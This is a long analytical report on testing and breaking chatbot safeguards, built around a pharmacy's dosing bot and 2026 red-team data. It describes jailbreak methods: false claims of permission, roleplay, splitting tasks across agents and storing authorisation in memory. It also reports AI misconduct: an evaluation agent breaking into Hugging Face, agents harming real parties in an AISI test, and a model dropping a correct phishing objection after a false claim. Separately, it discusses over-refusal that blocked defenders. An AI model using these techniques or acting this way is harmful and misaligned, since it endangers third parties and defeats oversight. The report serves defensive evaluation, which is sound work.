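In July 2026 an autonomous AI agent broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agent was an OpenAI product, and OpenAI (2026) acknowledged that the incident arose during one of its model evaluations. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that staff first tried to use leading commercial models to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events, but the providers' guardrails blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* identifies the commercial models as Claude Opus and Fable. The staff then switched to GLM-5.2, an open Chinese model, which they ran on their own machines.

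*The Safety Penalty*, published in August by Cisco's threat-research group Talos, treats the episode as a warning. Each refusal sends an analyst back to working by hand, which gives the intruder more time during a break-in. The attacker can choose an open model that refuses much less, or strip the safety training out of one. On this view, guardrails on commercial models mostly slow down the people who obey the rules. Talos advises security teams to measure how often their models refuse and to keep an alternative ready. They could host their own model, rent one without the provider's filters, or have software pass refused requests to a less restricted model. All of these require money or expertise, and the last leaves a team with two systems to maintain.

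The case is real, but the harm caused by switching models is hard to measure. Talos writes that the switch delayed the response. Hugging Face doesn't say how long the delay was, and says that with AI it finished in hours what would usually take days. The switch also meant that neither the attacker's data nor the stolen credentials had to leave Hugging Face's own systems. Hugging Face had staff who could set up another model at short notice, but a hospital or a school district might not.

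Hugging Face adds that its experience is "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". The best reason to agree comes from Talos's own research. According to IT Brew's *What's the answer when LLMs aid cyber adversaries?*, Talos examined real prompts from attackers and found little sophistication. Mostly the attackers said they had permission, often by claiming to be doing security testing, and the models complied. A guardrail loose enough to accept the Hugging Face investigators' requests would also have accepted those attackers' requests, because the wording and the malicious code are nearly the same in both cases.

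The disagreement is partly about who should set the guardrails. In a later newsletter, Cisco Talos says that it does not oppose guardrails, but argues that security teams should set their own and be able to lift particular ones with proper authorisation. That makes sense for a company's internal tools, because the company knows its staff, whereas a developer serving millions of strangers doesn't know who they are. The developer could still check a security team's identity in advance and loosen the filters for that account, much as the pharmacy could give its own pharmacists a separate login. Approval would then depend on a verified identity, which is harder to fake than a sentence in the prompt. This wouldn't help a firm that applied only after an attack had begun.

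Talos thinks open models have mostly caught up with commercial ones in reasoning. If they have, attackers can use open models instead, so strict filters on commercial models add less safety than they used to while hindering defenders just as much. The filters still matter a good deal for the strongest new commercial models, which open models have yet to match.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writes that whether people can misuse a model depends on its developer's safeguards "and how they test them". Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks* reports that the company has postponed the general release of some frontier models until its systems for detecting and preventing misuse meet a higher standard. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* describes the postponement more broadly, as a pause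 on the general release of new advanced models, and quotes Amodei on "costly delays". The pause is separate from the six-week delay in training the next model.

Neither news report gives the standard the filters must meet. The contests tested the weapons classifiers on a narrow range of questions, and a new model may need protection on others, most obviously cyberattacks, so we can't conclude that the weapons classifiers have failed. Few innocent questions resemble one about making a nerve agent, but security staff submit working attack code every day. A filter that has to let them through will be harder to build than one for chemical weapons.

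## Red-team exercises: how they are run, scored and read

A developer that holds back a model until its filters improve usually checks them by red-teaming. People try to make the system fail, with its owner's permission, so that the owner can find and fix its weaknesses. The practice is older than chatbots. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) describes it as a common tool of armies and computer security teams, whose "red team" attacks its own organisation within limits that prevent lasting damage. A pharmacy can red-team its chatbot on a much smaller budget.

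### Permission, the rule and the attacker

The exercise starts with written permission, because a red-teamer looks like an attacker in the logs. Anthropic distinguishes legitimate security work from harmful work by who is doing it and under what authorisation. The pharmacy's managers have to agree on the dates, accounts and limits. The company that supplies the model should agree too, or its monitoring may close the accounts halfway through. Some developers provide separate access for red-teaming. Under Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026), accepted testers get free use of a model with the live classifiers, but only for authorised red-teaming.

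The pharmacy should test a copy of its bot that holds invented patients' records and can't reach anyone or anything outside the test. Even specialists have had trouble keeping tests contained. In 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests leading models, disclosed that AI agents in one of its routine cyber evaluations had acted against real people and organisations.

Next, the team writes down what counts as a breach. "No dosing advice" is too vague to grade. Under a more workable rule, a reply fails if it tells a particular person how much of a medicine to take or how often. It fails even if the figure is right, or if the "person" is a character with the customer's age and illness. Quoting the leaflet is allowed. A reply that gives no dose but doesn't mention the pharmacist breaks a different rule, the duty to refer, which needs its own line on the score sheet.

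The team must also decide what kind of attacker to assume. The pharmacy might assume a customer with a chat window and a few hours to spare. OpenAI gave the institute much more access when the institute tested GPT-5.6, a family of models released in July 2026. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the testers could read the safety monitor's reasoning and the policy's exact wording, and could immediately see how the classifiers had labelled each attempt. Testers call this grey-box access. It helps them find weaknesses faster, so a failure overstates what an outsider could do in the same time, and a pass is stronger evidence than usual.

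The attacker's goal also matters. OpenAI worries most about universal jailbreaks, because a serious cyberattack takes dozens or hundreds of exchanges with the model, and needing a new trick for each would slow the attacker down. For the pharmacy, however, a single reply containing one personal dose is a complete breach, so a trick that works only once, for one medicine, still counts.

### Short and long conversations

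The test cases should include legitimate requests that resemble the forbidden ones, because otherwise a bot that refused everything would get full marks. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that the higher robustness scores of GPT-6 Luna, a small model, may partly reflect a tendency to refuse. The same document reports a test by SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, that included both harmful and harmless requests. With its safeguards on, GPT-6 Astra refused 82.9% of the requests it should have refused, compared with 66.2% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. But the share of harmless requests it allowed fell from 99% to 95.3%.

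A single-turn test consists of one message and one reply. Testers can easily run it thousands of times, and it is good for comparing versions. But it shows little about whether a refusal will hold, because a customer who is refused can write again. A multi-turn test lets the attacker read each reply and adjust the next message. This can show whether the bot still follows its rule after making a small concession or accepting a false claim.

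Some failures may emerge only over a much longer exchange. OpenAI simulates extended conversations about mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm, in which an artificial user responds to the model's latest reply. The grader checks every reply, whereas OpenAI's standard tests check only the last, and the score is the share of replies that follow the policy. That average can hide a serious failure, because a bot with 59 safe replies and one dangerous one still scores 98.3%. The pharmacy would do better to report both the share of safe replies and the share of conversations with at least one breach.

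Developers increasingly publish these results separately. Anthropic's June 2026 system card has separate sections for single-turn requests, multi-turn testing, adaptive attackers and a live bug bounty. The single-turn section is the one to skip for a reader who wants to know how a guardrail will hold up against a persistent customer.

### Attempts by people and by machines

The Indian Express' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, a New York Times account from May 2026, describes a session at the UK institute. Four experts asked a chatbot in various ways how to make a biological weapon, and it refused. They then used a custom algorithm to send it thousands of automated prompts, and it eventually complied. Typically, people think of an approach and software tries many more variations of it than they would type by hand.

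In tests by FAR.AI, an American research nonprofit, expert-guided attacks succeeded far more often than random ones. FAR.AI combined more than 60 publicly documented techniques into 1,000 random attacks and 500 expert-guided ones, then ran them all against each of four leading models. An attack counted as a universal jailbreak if it worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a subject such as chemical weapons. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026) reports that the random attacks yielded 63 universal jailbreaks of Grok 4.5 and 18 of Gemini 3.1 Pro, while the expert-guided attacks yielded 385 and 231. If each attack counts once, expert guidance raised the success rate from 6.3% to 77% on Grok and from 1.8% to 46% on Gemini.

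Neither kind of attack produced a universal jailbreak of Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, on which FAR.AI had spent over $14,200. Finding a universal jailbreak cost about $58 for Grok and $278 for Gemini.

Developers can search much harder. OpenAI spent more than 700,000 hours of graphics-processor time, or about 80 years on a single processor, looking for universal jailbreaks of GPT-5.6. The pharmacy doesn't need a search on that scale. It should probably start with a few staff members, including a pharmacist who knows how worried parents phrase their questions, and then have software vary the attempts that came closest to working.

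### Grading the answers

Evaluators then have to decide which attempts succeeded. Papers often reported success rates near 100%, but Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, found that the usual evaluation methods greatly overstated success compared with human judges. Jailbreaks that got past a model's safety training also tended to make the model less capable, so it agreed to help but produced something useless.

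Their remedy was a stricter grader. The rubric, which *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) reproduces, has a language model judge whether the answer is a refusal, then rate how convincing and how specific it is, each from 1 to 5. Suppose a refusal scores 0, and any other answer gets the average of its two ratings, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. An answer that agrees to help but offers only generalities might get a 2 on each, for a score of 0.25, while a grader that checks only for refusal would count it as a full success.

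The rubric also has a weakness, because a convincing and specific answer can still be wrong. For cyberattacks, OpenAI tests more directly whether the jailbroken model can still do the work. It ran GPT-5.6 on CyberGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks, with and without the best universal jailbreak its automated search had found for that model. With blocking switched off, the model completed 83.0% of the tasks under the jailbreak and 83.6% without it. The UK institute likewise reports that its universal jailbreaks extract answers nearly as accurate as those of an unguarded model. Jailbreaks that produce useless answers surely still exist, and some of the disguises that beat Anthropic's classifiers made the model's answers noticeably worse, but developers can no longer count on a jailbreak making the model less capable.

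*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) tested Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 4.8 with four families of automated attack on 7,826 harmful requests. Three judge models re-examined every apparent success and decided by majority vote whether it counted.

This precaution matters a good deal when successes are rare. Suppose that 1% of 100,000 attempts succeed, and that the first grader recognises all of these but also wrongly counts 2% of the failures as successes. It will report 2,980 successes, of which 1,980 are false, so the reported rate is almost three times the true one. If a panel then rejects nine tenths of the false successes, 198 remain and the estimate is much closer. However, a panel that sees only apparent successes can't find any that the first grader missed, so its corrections always lower the rate.

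There seems to be no general figure for how often automated graders agree with people that an operator could use. Souly and colleagues reported that their grader agreed with human judgements better than any earlier one, but that result applies to the kind of answers they tested. In the roleplay experiments of Chowdhury and colleagues, the grader was uncertain about roughly one answer in six. The UK institute has published a statistical framework for assessing such graders, but still counts checking their quality among its main methodological concerns.

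The pharmacy would have to measure it for its own rule. The pharmacy also needs a different standard, because "perhaps half a tablet" is neither specific nor convincing but is clearly dosing advice. Two pharmacists could separately label 200 conversations. If they often disagree, the rule needs rewriting before the pharmacy can judge the automated grader. If they mostly agree, the pharmacy can compare the grader's labels with theirs and examine the breaches it missed.

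### What repeated attempts add up to

Suppose each attempt has a 1% chance of success, independently of the others. The chance that all of 100 attempts fail is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, so the chance of at least one success is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

A guardrail that stops 99% of attempts will therefore probably fail against someone who makes 100 of them.

The same calculation shows that a chatbot can pass every test and still be vulnerable. If the true success rate were 1%, 300 independent attempts would all fail about 4.9% of the time, since 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049. So after 300 straight failures, a tester can say with 95% confidence only that the rate is no higher than about 1%. The 95% upper limit after n straight failures is roughly 3/n, so lowering it to 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 attempts without a success. A clean run of 300 tests therefore can't exclude a rate of 1%, which would mean 20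 breaches a month for a pharmacy whose customers press for a dose 2,000 times a month.

All of this assumes that attempts are independent, which they are not when an attacker learns from each reply and adapts. If the first attempt has a 0.1% chance of success and each later one gains 0.1 percentage points, the hundredth has a 10% chance, and the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is more than 99%. A tester who measured only first attempts and assumed independence would have predicted under 10%.

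Dependence between attempts can also help the guardrail, because a hundred rewordings of one bad idea may all fail for the same reason. An average can also hide large differences between requests. If half the forbidden requests never succeed and half succeed 2% of the time, the average is still 1%, but 100 attempts at each request would break only about 43% of them, compared with 63% if every request had the same 1% success rate. A tester who wants to know what happens over 100 attempts should therefore make 100 attempts and let the attacker learn from them.

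In OpenAI's multi-turn test with a budget of n attempts, the model passes only if it avoids giving unsafe help in every attempt.

### Repair and re-testing

When testers report a jailbreak, OpenAI tries to reproduce it, changes the safeguards and tests again. With the jailbreak that left its abilities intact, GPT-5.6 completed 10.0% of the CyberGym tasks when OpenAI first tried the jailbreak against the full set of safeguards, and none after OpenAI repaired them.

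Rerunning an attack after a repair shows only that the repair stops that particular attack. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reran the old jailbreaks, tried systematic variations of them and searched for new techniques. The old cyber jailbreaks and their variations produced no working exploits. The search for new techniques found jailbreaks that the first two tests had missed, which elicited help with developing exploits. OpenAI then addressed them.

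Collections of old attacks also tend to make the newest model look better than it is. In one fixed set of biology prompts, GPT-5.6 Sol resisted 5.8% of the attacks and GPT-6 Astra resisted 97.3%. OpenAI notes that it generated these prompts by instructing attacker models to break earlier GPT models, so it expected those models to score low. To check that Astra hadn't merely learned to recognise one attacker's habits, OpenAI took half the prompts from an attacker that wasn't used in training. The improvement looks real, but part of its size comes from how OpenAI chose the prompts.

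The final test has to cover exactly what customers will use. The Decoder reports that the UK institute found a universal jailbreak of GPT-5.5, an earlier model, and that OpenAI responded with several updates. A configuration problem then prevented the institute from verifying how well the final version resisted attacks.

The pharmacy needs to retest its bot after editing the system prompt as well as after changing the model, because a sentence added to make the bot friendlier may also make it more willing to comply with requests about doses. A fixed set of a few hundred cases, including every past failure in several wordings, is cheap enough to run after each edit. Having people try new attacks is expensive and can wait for larger changes. The fixed set should also keep its legitimate questions, since a hasty fix may well stop the bot from reading out the leaflet.

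### The UK AI Security Institute's findings

By late 2025, the UK AI Security Institute had tested more than 30 leading systems over two years. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published that December, states that the institute had found a universal jailbreak for every system whose safeguards it tested. The same is true of the 2026 models for which figures are public. The time the institute's experts needed to find a jailbreak has varied widely.

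| System and subject | Expert time to a universal jailbreak | Circumstances |
|---|---|---|
| Leading system of 2024–25, biological misuse | 10 minutes | A publicly known weakness still worked |
| Leading system released six months later, biological misuse | Over 7 hours | Testers had to develop a new attack |
| GPT-5.5, cyberattacks, spring 2026 | 6 hours | Worked on every malicious request in the test |
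| GPT-5.6, cyberattacks, summer 2026 | Often within hours | Grey-box access; successful in every round |

The institute's often-repeated finding of a fortyfold increase in effort comes from the first two rows. It compares two systems, and part of the difference arose because someone had already published an attack that worked on the earlier one. The later rows aren't evidence for or against a trend, because they cover a different subject and, for GPT-5.6, the testers had much more inside information. OpenAI had fixed the specific GPT-5.6 jailbreaks by launch, but the institute expected further testing to find similar ones.

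Protection also varies widely by subject and developer. Davies (2025), head of the institute's red team, says in the talk *State of Jailbreaks* that jailbreaks took about five hours for biological misuse but ten minutes for other harmful requests. Companies have put most of their effort into a small set of dangerous subjects, which Davies says is why a model can look very robust in its developer's own system card and then embarrass the company on social media soon after release. Some of the latest models took the team around 30 minutes to jailbreak, and others around five hours. A pharmacy's dosing rule is not among the subjects that developers defend most heavily, so the longer times don't indicate how well it will hold.

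An operator cannot rely on the most capable model to be the most resistant to attacks. The institute compared models' scores on a difficult science test with their resistance to attacks and found an R² of 0.097, so the scores accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in resistance. It concludes that robustness depends mostly on how much effort a company puts into its defences.

Attackers have also improved. In February 2026 the institute announced Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

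Much of this work relies on the companies' cooperation. Jones (2026), in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*, reports that Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 in September 2026 without submitting it to the institute, the first time it had done so.

### The Gray Swan contests

The institute's R² figure came from attacks collected in a public contest it ran in 2025 with Gray Swan, a company that builds tools for attacking and testing AI systems. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes how participants competed for cash prizes by attacking AI agents in realistic deployments through an online platform. Their targets included malicious code, misinformation and unlawful content. In one successful attack, of the kind the pharmacy would want to prevent, a user got an assistant over several turns to open another patient's medical records and reveal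 their contents.

Raconteur's *Inside the UK's AI Security Institute* reports 22 anonymised models, 1.8 million attempts and more than 62,000 harmful behaviours. These totals evidently come from this contest, although Raconteur credits them to the institute alone. Every model failed some of the time. On these figures, about 3.4% of attempts succeeded. If attempts were independent, 20 of them would give about an even chance of at least one success. But the total mixes beginners with experts, and first tries with attacks refined over days, so 3.4% does not estimate either an ordinary customer's or a skilled attacker's chance of success.

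According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Gray Swan held six rounds of the contest on indirect prompt injection between late 2025 and August 2026, with government institutes and several large developers. The scenarios cover coding, computer use and other tools, and the attacker tries to cause irreversible harm, such as leaking private data or moving money.

These rounds also supply attacks for later tests. Gray Swan ran 1,810 selected attacks from early 2026 against OpenAI's models and estimated the chance that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed, averaged over the scenarios. The average was 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 8.5% for GPT-6 Astra with its safeguards on. If all scenarios were equally vulnerable and all attempts independent, the chance per attempt would be about 2.1% for Sol and 0.6% for Astra. More likely, a few scenarios fail often and most hardly ever do. The attacks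 were also several months old when OpenAI released Astra, so the 8.5% doesn't measure what the same contestants could achieve by attacking Astra directly.

### Bug bounties

A bug bounty pays outsiders who find a weakness and report it privately. Software companies have long offered them, but a jailbreak is harder to define than a software bug. OpenAI's *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) promised $25,000 for the first single prompt that got the model to answer all ten of the programme's biology and chemistry questions from a fresh chat without triggering moderation. The first team to do so with several prompts would get $10,000. OpenAI (2026) has since turned its biology bounty into a continuing programme and doubled the top reward to $50,000. Anthropic pays up to $35,000 for each new universal jailbreak that reveals harmful biological information, depending on how detailed and accurate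 the answers are.

Some companies do not pay for reports of jailbreaks. In July 2025, Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Bug Bounties for Model Vulnerabilities* (2025) recorded no bounty at DeepSeek. Google's programme accepted some prompt-based attacks but excluded jailbreaks, and Meta's covered only privacy and security problems.

The higher rewards may mean that universal jailbreaks have become scarcer, or only that the companies fear them more. Outsiders can't easily tell, because participants in both programmes sign non-disclosure agreements, and Anthropic forbids them to publish even jailbreaks it has already fixed. The obvious reason for the secrecy is that anyone could use a published jailbreak. But *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs* objects that outsiders can't see which reports OpenAI accepts or why. When a company announces that its bounty produced no universal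 jailbreak, readers have to trust its judgement of what would have counted as one.

A dispute over Claude Fable 5 in the summer of 2026 was partly about what counts as a jailbreak. HEAL Security reports that, according to Anthropic, outside testers had spent over 1,000 hours before launch without finding a universal jailbreak. Within days of the release, a well-known jailbreaker known as Pliny the Liberator announced a way past the model's safeguards. SecurityWeek reports that Anthropic examined a researcher's examples and replied that some of the outputs had not come from Fable 5 and the rest contained only general, publicly available information. Both sides could be right under their own definitions, since a model can break its rules without producing anything dangerous.

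A common scale would help settle such arguments. Business Standard's *Explained* reports that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Google DeepMind, has released the first version of a framework for rating the severity of jailbreaks that bypass cybersecurity safeguards. Neither the framework nor the developers' biology bounties cover a rule like the pharmacy's, so a pharmacy that wanted outsiders to test its bot would have to set the terms and pay the rewards itself.

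### What a pass means

FAR.AI and the UK institute tested GPT-5.6 Sol differently, so their differing results can both be correct. FAR.AI combined techniques that were already public, and its 1,500 attacks produced no universal jailbreak. The UK institute's experts, who had a view of the safeguards' inner workings, developed their own techniques and had found a universal jailbreak in every round. OpenAI had repaired those jailbreaks before FAR.AI published its results. FAR.AI says that meeting its standard doesn't make a model secure.

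Similarly, four private red-teaming companies found no jailbreak of GPT-6 Astra that met OpenAI's criteria, but OpenAI, which had access to the model's reasoning and the internal policies, found new ones in its own search.

A pass is therefore informative only if the test conditions are reported with it. The pharmacy might record that three employees spent 40 hours in the customer chat window, that a script made 3,000 further attempts, and that neither obtained a personal dose from a particular version of the bot. That would be decent evidence that casual persuasion rarely works. If the script's attempts were independent, the rule of thumb would put the success rate below about 0.1%, but only for attempts like those. The test would provide very little evidence about how the bot would respond to a specialist with a new technique.

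The time needed to break a guardrail can keep rising even though no guardrail is unbreakable. Suppose an attacker tries k new approaches an hour and each has probability p of working. The average time to a success is then

1/(k × p) hours

If repairs remove the common weaknesses and cut p to a fortieth of its earlier value, an attack that took ten minutes will take nearly seven hours. Further repairs can lengthen that to weeks, but the attack will still succeed eventually unless p reaches zero. For many purposes a long delay is enough, since most customers will give up well before then.

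The delay can also shrink without any change to the guardrail. Automation raises k, and once someone publishes a working attack, others can copy it in minutes. The pharmacy should therefore repeat its tests every few months, adding newly published techniques, even if it hasn't changed the model or the system prompt.

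## Attacker logs and outside audits of live chatbots

Many of the best-known jailbreaks came from ordinary users who swapped prompts on forums and chat servers. Researchers have studied those exchanges, and more recently the logs that criminals leave on their own machines. Outsiders have also posed as users to test public chatbots.

### Jailbreak prompts shared online in 2023

In *Do Anything Now* (2023), Shen, Chen and colleagues collected 15,140 prompts that people had shared between December 2022 and December 2023. The prompts came from three Reddit forums, six Discord servers, three websites and two existing datasets. The researchers counted 1,405 of them (9%) as jailbreaks, in most cases because users had tagged them that way. Some of the sources existed purely for trading jailbreaks, so the 9% is not an estimate of how many chatbot users try one.

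Of the 803 accounts that posted jailbreaks, 79% did so only once. But 28 continued posting them for more than 100 days, and one refined and shared 36 jailbreaks over about eight months.

Shen and colleagues don't report what share of the jailbreaks used roleplay, but when they mapped the prompts by meaning, most jailbreaks lay close to ordinary prompts that ask ChatGPT to play a character or take part in a game or story. They point out that this makes jailbreaks hard to detect by meaning alone. A filter that blocked all prompts with similar meanings would also block a lot of harmless fiction.

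The jailbreaks fell into 131 families of similarly worded prompts. More than 90% of the families had fewer than nine prompts and circulated for an average of 42 days, while the 11 larger families averaged 208 days. The original DAN family circulated from January to October 2023. People may keep sharing a prompt after it stops working, so these figures don't show how long the prompts were effective.

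Tests on three versions of GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, give a better indication. Prompts from the 11 large families succeeded 68.5% of the time on the March 2023 version and 67.1% on the June version, but only 10.3% on the November version. The November version refused even to add one and one when the question came with a familiar jailbreak. Shen and colleagues inferred that OpenAI had added an undisclosed safeguard, evidently triggered by the jailbreak's wording regardless of the question. Small changes to the wording easily evaded it, raising the best prompt's success rate from 47.7% to as much as 85.7%.

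The test questions covered 13 subjects that OpenAI's usage policy restricted, including some that resemble an operator's compliance controls. The results are for the March version of GPT-3.5.

| Subject | Answered without a jailbreak | Average jailbreak | Best jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illegal activity | 5.3% | 51.7% | 100% |
| Health consultation | 60.0% | 61.6% | 99.3% |
| Legal opinion | 78.0% | 77.9% | 100% |
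| Financial advice | 80.0% | 74.6% | 100% |

The jailbreaks made a large difference for illegal activity but, on average, almost none for health, legal and financial advice, because the model usually answered those questions anyway. Some jailbreaks made it less likely to answer, since a model playing an outrageous character may decline a dull question as out of character. The model is long out of date, but the table illustrates why a record of jailbreaks is a poor guide to breaches of a rule like the pharmacy's, since most people who wanted regulated advice didn't need a jailbreak to get it.

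### Logs from criminals' machines

The logs that Cisco Talos analysed in August 2026 come from hackers who were mostly trying to get something done, whereas people who post jailbreaks may be curious, bored or showing off. Coding assistants such as Claude Code, Codex and Cursor store the user's prompts on the user's own computer. Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* reports that lapses in the hackers' own security exposed these records online.

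Talos found that users mostly just claimed to own the system under attack or to have permission to test it, and this often worked. Others described the work as a security competition or a bug bounty hunt. Some stored a general claim of permission in the assistant's memory, so it carried over to later sessions. Talos found no sophisticated encoding.

Attackers also divided the work into pieces that each looked harmless, exploiting a weakness that Glukhov and colleagues had described in theory. Infosecurity Magazine's *Cybercriminals Bypass AI Safety Controls by Splitting Malicious Tasks Across Multiple Sessions* describes a toolkit that split an attack among more than a dozen AI agents, none of which had the full objective.

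In one case from the logs, an operator was building a system to send mass email to tens of millions of addresses from several sources. The model objected that the recipients had never signed up, and called the plan "phishing-adjacent". When the operator falsely claimed that the recipients were former users of the operator's own site, the model dropped its objection and made up an innocent explanation for the datasets' names, which pointed to other companies. The model's first assessment was correct, but it abandoned that assessment after accepting a claim it couldn't check, much like the airline bot that accepted a traveller's story about insurance.

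Talos concludes that the guardrails "did not provide much protection", but its own cases are mixed, and the guardrails evidently slowed users down even where they didn't stop them. One model helped a user build a basic tool for flooding websites with traffic. Once the real purpose became clear, the model resisted repeatedly, and every further improvement took a long argument. Models often demanded proof of authorisation from novices looking for bug rewards. In another set of 64 sessions, a model refused to run an exploit against a live website without written permission, yet in other conversations it accepted a user's unsupported claim to own the server. One attacker argued at length with a model that kept refusing, then switched to one with no safety training.

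Talos reports no overall count of requests or refusals, so the guardrails' failure rate is unknown. Failures are also overrepresented in such logs because of how the logs come to light. Suppose 1,000 people make a criminal request, and the model refuses 900 of them, who give up after one message. The other 100 succeed and exchange 100 messages each. The guardrail has stopped 90% of the users, but about 92% of the messages come from those who got through, so an analyst who reads whatever turns up will mostly see successful attacks.

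The exposed logs are also a biased sample, because careful criminals presumably leave fewer logs in public, and they may use cleverer methods than the ones Talos found. Some of the users may not have been criminals. Talos admits that it was often hard to tell whether users who claimed to be doing authorised security work were telling the truth.

The pharmacy's public bot can ignore claims of permission, because claiming to be a nurse doesn't entitle any customer to a personal dose. Some of the claims made to a coding assistant are true, so it can't simply ignore them.

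The logs also can't show how much the claims of permission mattered, because some of the models might have helped without them. In the controlled experiments by Meincke and colleagues, an appeal to authority raised compliance by only 10 percentage points.

### Four audits

Audits start from a fixed set of requests, so they can produce a rate. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, published *Investigating LLM Jailbreaking of Popular Generative AI Web Products*. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, posed as teenagers for *Fake Friend* (2025). *Online Harms AI Audit* (Steel, Owen and Bridgman, 2026), from McGill University in Canada, tests four chatbots on categories of harm taken from a Canadian bill. *Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, 2026) reports tests by Cisco, Talos's parent company.

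| Audit | What it tested | Attempts | Who judged success | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit 42 | 17 web products, November 2024 | 3,400 for each of eight goals | Researchers, by hand | 20.7–28.3% with one message and 39.5–54.6% with several, on the safety goals |
| Center for Countering Digital Hate | GPT-4o, 2025 | 60 prompts, 20 times each | Researchers, by hand | 53% |
| Steel and colleagues | ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Meta AI, 2026 | 420 conversations | A language model | 35% overall; 2–67% by system |
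| Conley and Chang | 15 models from five companies, 2026 | 6,986 multi-turn attacks | Cisco's own labelling process | 7.9–88.3% by model |

Each of the 17 products Unit 42 tested was vulnerable to at least one attack, although Unit 42 had expected finished products to have stronger protection than the models inside them. Stories worked best, with success rates of 52.1% to 73.9% depending on the attacker's goal, followed by roleplay at 48.5% to 69.9%. The success rate of DAN prompts had fallen to between 7.5% and 9.2%, which suggests that developers had learned to block a famous prompt but not roleplay in general.

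In the table, multi-turn attacks succeed more often on average than single-message attacks. But the single-message average includes DAN and other weak methods, while Unit 42 chose the two multi-turn methods it had found most effective. Those two succeeded 45.9% and 43.2% of the time on the safety goals, less often than a single message containing a well-made story.

The products protected private data much better. Attempts to extract personal information failed, and a direct order to reveal the system prompt worked 9.9% of the time. That low rate is little reassurance to operators, since attackers can succeed without seeing the policy.

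### The app and the model behind it

In the best-known part of *Fake Friend*, researchers opened three free ChatGPT accounts with a stated age of 13. Through each account, they asked 20 prepared questions about self-harm, eating disorders, or drugs and alcohol in a conversation of up to two hours. When ChatGPT refused, the researchers could get an answer by saying the information was for a friend or a presentation. They labelled an answer harmful if it could lead to injury or unsafe behaviour.

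The Associated Press reviewed more than three hours of these exchanges. PBS's *Study says ChatGPT giving teens dangerous advice on drugs, alcohol and suicide* (2025) reports that the chatbot typically gave a warning and then a detailed, personalised answer. A test that looked only for a warning or a helpline number would have passed many of those answers.

The 53% rate comes from a separate test. To get more data, the Center for Countering Digital Hate sent the same 60 questions 20 times each through the API, the connection that lets other companies' software use the model. This bypassed the three teenage accounts, so the result of 638 harmful answers out of 1,200 measures how the model replied to these questions, not how often the ChatGPT app failed a user it believed to be 13. Repetition also makes the sample look larger than it is, since 20 answers to one question are little evidence of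 how the model would answer a different one.

Steel and colleagues directly tested how far API results apply to the app. They had one language model attack each chatbot over several turns, starting from a harmless cover story. Another model graded the replies with the StrongREJECT rubric, and a score of 0.75 or more counted as a success. They tried ten forbidden goals in both English and French, up to three times each, for at most 60 conversations per system.

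| Chatbot | Attack success through the API | Attack success in the app |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 62% | 38% |
| Gemini | 62% | 67% |
| Meta AI | Not available | 5% |

Claude Haiku, a small Anthropic model, gave in during only 2% of API conversations, and the Claude app also resisted well. With 60 conversations per system, chance could easily explain the difference between Gemini's two rates, but not the difference between Gemini and Claude.

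ChatGPT's app did much better than its API. Extra safeguards may explain the gap, but the app also mostly ran a smaller model than the one tested through the API, and Steel and colleagues could not separate the two explanations. Meta AI's rate was low because a classifier blocked the requests before the model could answer. An auditor who tests only the API can therefore be badly wrong about the app. The pharmacy rents its model through an API, so the API figure is more relevant to it, and it won't get any protection that exists only in the developer's app.

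### Persistence over several turns

The Next Web's *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found*, published in July 2026, relays a Wall Street Journal report that Cisco's researchers got past the guardrails of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini within five turns. The researchers gradually steered the conversation towards biological weapons. Amy Chang, who heads the research, said that no model can be completely protected from a user who persists long enough.

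The claim in the article's headline that success rates "hit 88%" is misleading, because 88% is not the rate at which chatbots gave out information about biological weapons. The article's range of 8% to 88% and its number of models match those in the study that Conley and Chang had published in May. In that study, the 88% is for one model, Grok 4.1 Fast with its reasoning switched off, and covers many kinds of forbidden request. Multi-turn attacks succeeded 11% to 16% of the time against the Claude models, 12% to 25% against OpenAI's models and 73% against Gemini 3 Pro.

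The May study is more useful for its results on persistence. Attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 2.2% of the time with single prompts and 11.2% of the time over multiple turns. For GPT-5.4, the rates were 2.7% and 24.7%. Some of Amazon's models were less vulnerable over multiple turns, with Nova Micro's rate falling from 64.9% to 30.9%. Single-prompt success rates were therefore a poor guide to success in longer conversations. Switching on Grok's reasoning cut its multi-turn rate from 88.3% to 43.5%, and an operator who turned reasoning off to save money might not realise that this made multi-turn attacks more likely to succeed.

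Roleplay was again the strongest of the five multi-turn strategies, with an average success rate of 29.9%, compared with 20.0% for the weakest. The differences between models were far larger, at around 80 percentage points or more for every strategy. An operator would therefore gain more from choosing a resistant model than from guarding against one strategy.

Conley and Chang tested the models without the system prompts and filters that a finished product would have. They also deliberately chose difficult prompts, and warn against reading the results as rates of real-world incidents.

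### Replies, fixes and false refusals

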